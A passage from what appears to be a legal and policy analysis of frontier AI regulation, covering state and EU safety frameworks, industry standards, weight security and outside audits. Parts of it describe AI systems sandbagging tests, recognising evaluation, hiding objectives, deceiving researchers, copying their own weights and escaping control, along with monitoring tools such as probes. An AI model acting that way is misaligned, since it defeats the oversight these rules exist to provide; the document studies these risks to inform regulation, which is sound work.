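4 April is a Sunday, and general rules on counting time may move some deadlines to the next working day. But a company that already has to report to New York by 23 March gains little by waiting to report to California. It can send California the same facts on the same day and amend both reports later.

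Publishing the company's new framework with the model on 15 March would be better than waiting until 31 March, because it would let readers check the transparency report against the framework.

The incident may also reveal errors in the release documents. If it shows that users can bypass a safeguard the system card describes as effective, the company should correct the card and update its EU Model Report, in addition to filing the incident reports.

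The calendar should also include recurring duties. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so on a three-month schedule the first summary of internal-use risk would be due around 1 April. Unlike California, New York allows a different schedule only if its supervising office agrees.

An event can be reportable in one place and not another. The EU Code expressly counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would more plausibly be reportable in the EU than in California, if the Code covered the model involved.

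### Launch speed and complete evidence

Suppose the developer in the example finishes training on Friday 5 March and its outside evaluator needs ten business days. The evaluator would finish on 19 March, four days after the planned release. The company could delay the launch, release an earlier version that the evaluator has already tested, or launch without the evaluation. If its framework promises an outside evaluation before every release, launching without one would violate the framework, even if the company says in the system card that the evaluation is unfinished.

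Product teams have good reasons to resist long delays. Competitors may release first, and customers may be waiting for improvements, including better safeguards. Some evidence, such as a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices with biology, takes months to collect. A company that waited for every such study might never release an up-to-date model.

A fixed launch date puts pressure on the people testing the model. An evaluator who finds a problem two days before launch may have to argue for a delay after the marketing campaign has started. Internal messages about deadlines could also matter in court. California's Attorney General blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and such messages could support or undermine that allegation.

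The best way to limit this pressure is to list, before anyone sees the test results, the evidence that must be complete before release. The list should include every test and safeguard that the framework requires by then, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Long-term studies can continue after release if the company describes them as unfinished and does not rely on their results.

Testing can also start earlier. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reporting, independent of launches, saves time and removes the incentive to rush assessments just before deployment. A company that tests its models every few months would have most of its evidence before it chose a release date, and would only need to check what had changed since. It would still need time to test the final version, so engineers need to agree on a date after which they will not retrain the model without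 moving the launch.

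## How far do industry standards help a company defend its choices?

A company can use an evidence file to prove that it did what it promised in its framework. To prove that the promise was sensible, it also needs a benchmark it didn't create itself, and industry standards are the obvious candidates.

The first of the ten matters the California Legislature listed is how a framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The most relevant U.S. guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The most likely source of industry consensus is the Frontier Model Forum, a group the developers themselves set up.

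Citing a voluntary standard in a safety framework can make it binding. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, is an information security standard that requires regular internal audits. If a developer promises in its framework to follow the standard and then stops the audits, it has broken its framework, and California can seek a penalty. A developer that only calls a standard an influence, as OpenAI does with ISO 42001 and NIST's framework, takes on much less risk. But the citation also does little to defend the developer's choices, because nobody can check how much the standard influenced them.

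### What the main standards cover

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out whom a system could affect), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). A developer can use them to check whether its own framework is missing a stage. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but doesn't set a limit for that risk.

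NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to NIST's page for *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Removing them would hardly affect the framework's coverage of catastrophic risk as the states define it. But misinformation overlaps with harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers, so the new edition may be less useful in Europe.

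ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation sets objectives, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Outside bodies can certify that it meets the standard. The standard applies equally to a hospital that uses a chatbot and a company that trains frontier models.

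The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports relate much more closely to safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and in 2025 it published reports on risk thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards and third-party assessment. A developer can cite them to show that its method resembles its competitors'. The reports describe practice, though, and contain no requirements that an outside body could certify.

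Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act through a joint committee. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development. The most important so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, written for providers of high-risk AI systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

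Two other drafts cover subjects that frontier developers must also address. CEN-CENELEC sent *AI Risk Management* (2026) to its national members for comment in May 2026. That month it also sent them *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, which it plans to publish in January 2027.

### Presumption, recognised route or evidence

Following a standard can create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law, give the company a recognised way to show that it complies, or merely serve as evidence that it behaved reasonably.

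Under the AI Act, only European harmonised standards create a presumption that a company following them complies with the law. The European Commission requests such a standard, reviews it, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities, who must show that a company following the standard does not comply.

EN 18286 is the first standard under the EU AI Act to give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. If a maker of hiring software follows EN 18286, a regulator who doubts its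 quality management has to show where it falls short. A frontier developer that follows it gets no presumption about its systemic-risk duties, because the standard does not cover them.

Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a general-purpose model that meets a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. But the Commission's current request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC concerns only high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission decided to test the Code of Practice before launching standards for general-purpose models.

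Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice, such as the EU Code, to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by such other means.

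Signing the Code of Practice has practical advantages. The AI Office and the company work from the same list of commitments, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep them. It must also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Commission's FAQ describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. If the AI Office thinks a signatory accepts too much risk, the company can't rely on its signature alone and has to defend its reasoning.

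Practice in other industries may affect how strictly officials read the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who is responsible for managing risk, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't law, but a signatory that departs from it should be ready to explain why.

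In California, New York and Illinois, following an industry standard is only evidence. It could help a company show that a false statement about its safeguards was reasonable, which California's good-faith exception requires. It would not excuse the separate offence of failing to follow its own framework.

Other states have given standards more legal weight. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 series. Texas's 2025 AI law protects some companies that find their own violations through internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI supplement. California's SB 53 contains no similar defence.

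American courts have also long refused to treat industry custom as a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none either, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold an AI developer liable after a catastrophe if the developer and its competitors had all skipped a cheap safeguard.

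The table shows the effect of each document for the developer of a frontier model.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | In the three states | In the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Published; under revision | Evidence | Evidence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | Evidence | Evidence |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Published | Evidence of industry practice | Evidence of industry practice |
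| EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal | Evidence | Presumption for high-risk systems only |
| Draft European standards on risk management and cybersecurity | Not yet final | Weak evidence | No presumption |
| EU Code | In use | Evidence | Recognised route |

### Securing model weights under ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is a natural standard to cite in the passage on protecting unreleased weights, because it covers secrecy and protection against tampering, and many companies are already certified. The table shows how the standard's main steps apply to the weights.

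| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Define which parts of the company are covered | The system includes the computers that store the weights | A company may certify its customer service and leave out its research computers |
| Assess the risks | The company considered theft and tampering by staff and outsiders | Whether it considered a model copying its own weights |
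| Choose controls, and justify leaving out any of the 93 on the standard's list | The company uses measures such as encryption, access limits and logging | How strong each measure is |
| Accept the remaining risk | A responsible person approved it | How capable an attacker would have to be to succeed |
| Audit and correct | Someone checks that the controls operate | Whether a determined attack would get through |

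A certificate shows that a company manages its security systematically, but not that its model weights are safe from a particular attacker. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers with very different protections can both meet the standard. For example, one might design its controls to stop ordinary criminals and allow 400 employees to copy the weights, while the other prepares for a foreign intelligence service and allows no employee to copy them alone.

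RAND's 2024 research report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. The report has no special legal status, but a developer can use its levels to state which attackers its controls are meant to stop.

Official guidance more specific to AI is being drafted. NIST has a draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The consultancy KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators might use it as a benchmark for diligence even though it is voluntary. The draft European cybersecurity standard is supposed to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its security goal, which ISO/IEC 27001 lacks. However, the European draft is meant for high-risk systems and may not be suited to preventing the theft of frontier model weights.

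A defensible passage in a framework would therefore combine the standard with the company's own commitments. For example, a developer could write: "Our ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers every system that stores unreleased weights. No employee acting alone can export weights. We design these controls to stop organised criminals and malicious insiders, but not the most capable state agencies." An outsider could check the certificate's scope, an auditor could test the export rule, and readers would know which attackers the company doesn't claim to stop.

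### Why use standards at all?

Standards give companies and regulators shared terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both use tiers for cyber risk, but a tier at one company may not match a tier at the other. If both used the same definition and the same test, a regulator could compare their models directly.

Industry standards also make judgements about a company's choices less arbitrary. After an incident, almost any safeguard looks inadequate, and a company that chose its own method may struggle to show that the choice was reasonable at the time. A published standard gives the court a reference that neither side wrote for the case. It helps a small agency too, because the agency can ask why a company departed from an accepted method without having to design a method itself.

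A standard provides these benefits only if it addresses the risk in dispute. The general management standards don't set a limit for catastrophic risk, so a company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 while setting a weapons threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. An American limit doesn't seem imminent either. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, listed its priorities as AI adoption, the international environment, competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries, according to slides from NIST (2026). The list doesn't mention catastrophic risk, though work on it could fall under secure deployment.

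Management standards could still help with internal audit, which Stelling and colleagues found lacking in most frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, so a company that adopted it properly would improve on those frameworks, whatever thresholds it chose. But a certificate may not be enough in Europe. According to the Commission's FAQ, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the AI Act's quality management system, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

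#### Who writes the standards

Companies also help write the standards that regulators later use to judge them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the European committee. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the complaint also said that the public can't see meeting minutes or find out which interests the members represent.

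The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it monitors the work closely. Seven of its officials attend as observers, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, and if it does cite one, the European Parliament or a member state can object. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

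Those safeguards are useful, but they don't show that the committee is balanced. The Commission had told the complainant that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that transparency mattered because harmonised standards are part of EU law. In November she asked the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

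The objection applies even more strongly to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that the laws regulate. These companies know the most about testing frontier models, so ignoring their reports would be foolish. But a court or regulator should treat agreement among them as evidence of what companies do, and ask separately whether those practices are enough.

#### Standards that arrive late

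Writing a standard takes years, while developers release new models every few months. The draft European cybersecurity standard was due out for comment in August 2025 but did not go out until May 2026. In a law that simplified the AI Act, lawmakers acknowledged that late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the two bodies publish a standard without a final formal vote if the consultation goes well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but a company could follow a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

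Management standards go out of date more slowly than model tests. A rule that someone independent must check the safety team's work is as useful now as it was in 2023, while a test from that year may be far too easy for current models. The standards that last longest therefore tend to give the least guidance on how dangerous a model is. A developer can sensibly rely on them for governance and security management, but it has to justify its own thresholds and tests with current evidence.

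## What can an outside assessment prove?

When a company says it meets a standard, outsiders may have only its word for it. An outside assessment can replace some of that trust with evidence. How much depends on which of three jobs the assessor has taken on.

| | Testing a model | Auditing compliance | Certifying a management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | Did the company do what its framework and the law required? | Does the company have a working system for managing risk? |
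| Access needed | The model, ideally with its reasoning traces and a version with few safeguards | Internal records, unredacted documents and staff | Policies, staff and a sample of records |
| Conclusion it can support | This version did certain things under certain conditions | The company kept or broke particular commitments during the period | The system met the standard when the certifier examined it |
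| What it leaves open | Behaviour in other conditions or after more training | Whether the commitments were strict enough | Whether any particular model is safe |

Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. An outside tester would give the model relevant tasks and report how well it did. An auditor would check that the test took place before launch, on the version customers received, and that the right executive approved the result. A certifier would check that the company has a procedure for planning such tests and correcting mistakes. All three could report favourably even if the company had set its danger threshold far too high, unless someone had asked them to judge the threshold.

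A certificate for an ISO management standard normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year, so it can outlast several generations of models.

### What METR could conclude about GPT-5

METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful example of a model test because METR explained what its conclusions depended on. METR had access to the model for about four weeks before release and assessed whether it could speed up AI research more than tenfold, copy itself and survive outside human control, or systematically mislead and sabotage the researchers working on it.

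METR mainly measured how long software tasks could get before GPT-5's success rate fell to 50%, judging each task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The result was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR judged that all three dangers would require much greater ability, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways.

Test scores alone could not support that conclusion, because a model might do badly on purpose. METR therefore read some of GPT-5's reasoning traces and obtained assurances from OpenAI about the model and its training, though METR could not fully verify them. In some traces, GPT-5 recognised that it was being tested and even named METR. The report did not cover biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it before publication.

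METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 a year later was shorter and narrower. Both reviews give evidence about a model's abilities, but neither was an audit of the company.

### The limits of behavioural tests

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough. It is much harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous tendency. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is approximately:

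Maximum failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, assessors can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. At a rate just under that limit, a model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. More tests of the same kind cannot tell the two apart. Better methods may reveal more hidden behaviour, but a clean result still doesn't prove there was none.

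Their argument applies only to claims that a model lacks a hidden property. They accept that behavioural tests are often sufficient to show that a model has a certain ability, or to measure its bias or robustness under specified conditions.

Seth and Sankarapu compare laws and guidelines using a scale with five levels of access. At the lowest level, an assessor sees only how the model behaves. Higher levels add documents, then partial and full access to the model's internals, and finally the kind of access a state might have. The "audit gap" is the difference between the access that a law's claims seem to require and the access that outside evaluators usually get. They place California's SB 53 in the worst of three categories and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk in the middle one. AI Verify, Singapore's testing scheme, does best because many of its claims are narrow enough to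 test.

The rating for California depends on a generous reading of the law. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own methods and describe them honestly, but not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can meet a law's literal requirements without making its safety claims verifiable, and say they measure only whether outsiders could check those claims. They also wrongly list civil penalties among the provisions California dropped when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

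This argument is stronger against companies' voluntary statements. When a developer writes in a system card that misalignment risk is low, it is making a claim about how the model will behave when nobody is testing it. Signatories to the EU Code face the same difficulty when they justify accepting a risk of losing control of a model.

#### Looking inside the model

Assessors can instead examine the model's internal computations. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what a model is computing, did much better than a team without access to the data. They also cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest responses, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive ones.

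Even those results would leave an assessor with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. The probe might still help an assessor choose which responses to investigate, but it would not prove that the model was honest.

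Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose limiting how much weight laws give to behavioural evidence. They also propose expanding the voluntary access that companies already give testers to include probes and comparisons of a model before and after training. The first proposal is easier to adopt now. A company could state in its system card that its tests found no deception under listed conditions, without claiming that the model isn't deceptive.

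### What an audit of records can catch

Many safety statements are about what the company did, so an auditor can check them without examining the model's internals. For example, a company might claim, "We tested the released version for four risks before launch." An auditor can compare the test logs with the version customers received and the date they first had access. If engineers retrained the model after the last test, the claim is false regardless of any hidden objectives the model has.

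An audit can also reveal what a company has left out. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal incident log could have discovered that the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of the times it lost control of agents during testing.

Audits can also help model testers. METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5, and an auditor with access to training records could check some such assurances. Combining an audit with model testing would give a stronger result than either alone.

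Showing that a company followed its procedures doesn't establish that its model is safe. Staff may have falsified the records, the framework may contain few promises worth checking, or the company may have quietly weakened those promises. Seth and Sankarapu borrow some of their terminology from financial auditing, where researchers have long studied the gap between what auditors can verify and what the public expects of them. A headline such as "AI company passes safety audit" would probably lead readers to think the auditor had verified more than it had.

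### The Illinois audit

The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's text limits the audit to the section of the act that contains the framework duty. That section also covers transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk, and it bans false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the company told the truth as well as whether it followed its procedures. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not determine whether the company reported every incident it should have, but would still check whether it followed its framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

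Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The section doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it's less clear whether a separate consulting contract would. The section also doesn't require a developer to change auditors after a certain number of years.

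The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The work must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but an auditor will have to adapt them to questions such as whether a company tested the right version of a model.

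The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the company substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- any conflicts of interest, and the procedures for managing them;
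- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The methods section may be the most useful part of an auditor's report for outside readers. A finding of substantial compliance is much stronger evidence if the auditor interviewed staff and traced a sample of decisions through the original records than if the auditor only read policies.

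Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. National Law Review (2026) describes the state as receiving full reports, which doesn't match the act. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

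The act sets no deadline for completing an audit. It requires the company to retain an auditor each year, and the 30 days begin only when the company receives the report. A company that hired its first auditor in January 2028 might not publish anything until late that year or later. A prudent company would put a delivery date in the contract, since a regulator could reasonably argue that an unfinished audit does not count as a yearly audit.

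A developer that fails to obtain an audit faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review. An unfavorable report isn't itself a violation, but it would give the Attorney General a signed account of where the company had broken the law. That risk makes the audit a serious check, but it gives the company a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

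Illinois also requires developers to publish their transparency reports' risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then compare releases automatically, but only on what the developers had chosen to report.

Congress is considering a bipartisan bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, that would similarly require independent audits as part of a national standard.

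### Outside evaluators in the EU and California

The EU Code concentrates on testing models. Its safety chapter, reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need them for a risk if its model is similar in safety to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it started looking early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

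A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and suitable information security. The signatory must provide enough access, information, time and resources for a proper test. After release, it must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions. Their work can reveal problems that a short test before launch missed.

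These conditions address some of the weaknesses in METR's reviews, especially limited time and access, but they do not require anyone to audit whether the company followed its framework. The AI Office can investigate that itself, with powers a private auditor lacks.

California requires the least, since a company only has to disclose any role third parties played. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 begin to do so by regulating the assessors.

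### What SB 813 and AB 1405 do

SB 813 lets California designate assessors as independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing it, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has the necessary expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. An assessor can't depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. It may accept payment at reasonable market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

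Each designated organization must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. Companies do not have to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a voluntary framework. The agency must make clear that publishing its criteria does not amount to endorsing any AI system.

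AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report an auditor's misconduct to a state agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must not stop employees from whistleblowing or retaliate against those who do. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to a state board.

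The registration rule may not affect model testers much. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a group such as METR could test what a model can do without registering, but would probably have to register before auditing a company's compliance with SB 53.

Lawmakers also weakened AB 1405's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. In the final version, the first ban lasts only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job at a company soon after giving it a favourable report. A general ban on relationships that could impair independence replaces the second ban.

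#### Did any legal protection survive?

SB 813 originally offered developers much more legal protection. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private organisation had certified. An early text of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which someone injured by the model would have needed evidence to overcome.

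Neither protection is in the final law. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, performing an audit under an identified standard is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can reply that it was superficial or covered the wrong risk. The court decides how much weight to give the audit.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed the bill after its last major amendments. It argued that companies might feel forced to buy audits to defend themselves in court, since the bill directs courts to consider them. It wanted the bill to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. It also objected that the bill gives identified standards a role in lawsuits without explaining who identifies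 them or how.

The second objection is stronger. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups on identifying standards but doesn't set out a formal procedure for adopting them, so a developer can't be sure which audits a court will treat as relevant. The first objection partly describes how negligence law already works, because a plaintiff can usually argue that a careful company would have hired an outside expert. The final law does rule out liability based solely on not meeting one of these standards.

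SB 813 doesn't change SB 53's penalties either. Under that law, an audit is only evidence, just as following an industry standard is.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, three days after Newsom signed those laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic committed to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

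Embedding an evaluator inside the company could solve some of the problems with short reviews before a launch. The evaluator could examine a model during training, follow changes between versions and see how staff respond to bad results. This would combine some of a model tester's access with some of an auditor's. The evaluator could also examine models that the company uses internally and never releases.

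Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. The arrangement will be more credible if the evaluators have a fixed term, can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and can't lose their access for reporting bad news. Without those protections, a company could cite the evaluators' presence as evidence of safety even if they had objected to a release.

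The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Donald Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

An auditor under the accord could still do useful work, particularly if the company published the findings. But a company that abandons the accord's auditor risks mainly its reputation, whereas in Illinois, from 2028, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer has no audit. A company that dismissed its outside auditor but still claimed to have one could, however, break the ordinary laws against deceiving customers.

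### Who pays, and who is qualified?

Under the Illinois act and SB 813, a company may choose and pay its own assessor. Banning payment that depends on the result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the assessor still hopes to win next year's contract. That incentive could be strong, because only a handful of companies train models above the state threshold, and a specialist firm that lost one client might lose a large share of its income.

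Evidence from another industry suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings repeated as a check. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less in response.

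The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution readings are also easier for a second auditor to repeat than judgements about a company's internal controls. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that auditors report differently when the companies they audit don't hire them. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted that approach.

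Utah lawmakers were discussing whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors, state representative Doug Fiefia said at a panel in Washington in December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. Illinois has only partly defined this, because a vague framework leaves its auditors little to measure.

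Illinois could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund, since it already charges large developers for the cost of supervision. Companies might object to giving an auditor they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets. The state could let a company reject an auditor for a stated security reason or a conflict of interest involving a competitor, but not choose the replacement.

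Evaluators can also refuse payment. METR took no fee for testing Opus 5.5, but it depended on Anthropic for access. An evaluator that wants to test the next model still has a reason to avoid offending the company, so a legal right of access would help more than a rule about fees.

The supply of assessors is a separate problem. Seth and Sankarapu name only four outside evaluators now working with frontier developers: METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. These groups know how to test models, but tracing a decision through a company's records is a different skill. Accounting firms have that skill but are weaker at testing models. Teams that combine both kinds of expertise, which the act allows, seem the most realistic way to meet the Illinois requirement by 2028.

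Stricter entry requirements could make the shortage worse. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 does not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work or recognised accreditation. Those requirements would be sensible in an established profession, but in a new one they could exclude almost everybody, or leave the work to a few large firms that already sell other services to the same companies. California's agency could begin with provisional designations, have a second team repeat part of each assessor's early work, and raise the minimum experience as more people qualify.

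## Can one set of documents satisfy every jurisdiction?

In 2028, Illinois auditors will start checking whether companies follow safety frameworks that California and New York can also enforce. Writing one text for all three states would be cheaper. Mondaq recommends a single compliance programme because the laws' core duties are similar. It calls the three laws a de facto national framework, the same phrase OpenAI used when it endorsed the Illinois bill.

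The claim is largely right for the two main public documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in California and New York as identical, which slightly overstates the match because only New York requires a framework to describe each matter "in detail". But a text that meets New York's standard should also meet the other two.

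The claim is weaker for filings, deadlines and enforcement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls some of New York's provisions "a marked departure" from California's. The New York State Senate's text makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a company that complies with California's law must still comply with New York's. If it broke one promise in a shared framework, it could owe up to $1 million in California and another $1 million in New York for a first violation.

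The laws may also diverge. Governor Hochul said in September that she would explore ways to build on New York's act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. California is considering baseline safety standards. Other states could copy the template and add to it. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, had the same compute and revenue thresholds. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

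### Which documents can a company share?

| Document | What one version can cover | What needs a local addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three states, if it meets New York's wording | EU: acceptance criteria and wider risks |
| Transparency report | All three states, inside a system card | Illinois: machine-readable risk summaries. EU: a Model Report |
| Critical safety incident report | The same facts | A separate filing in each state; different incident categories in the EU |
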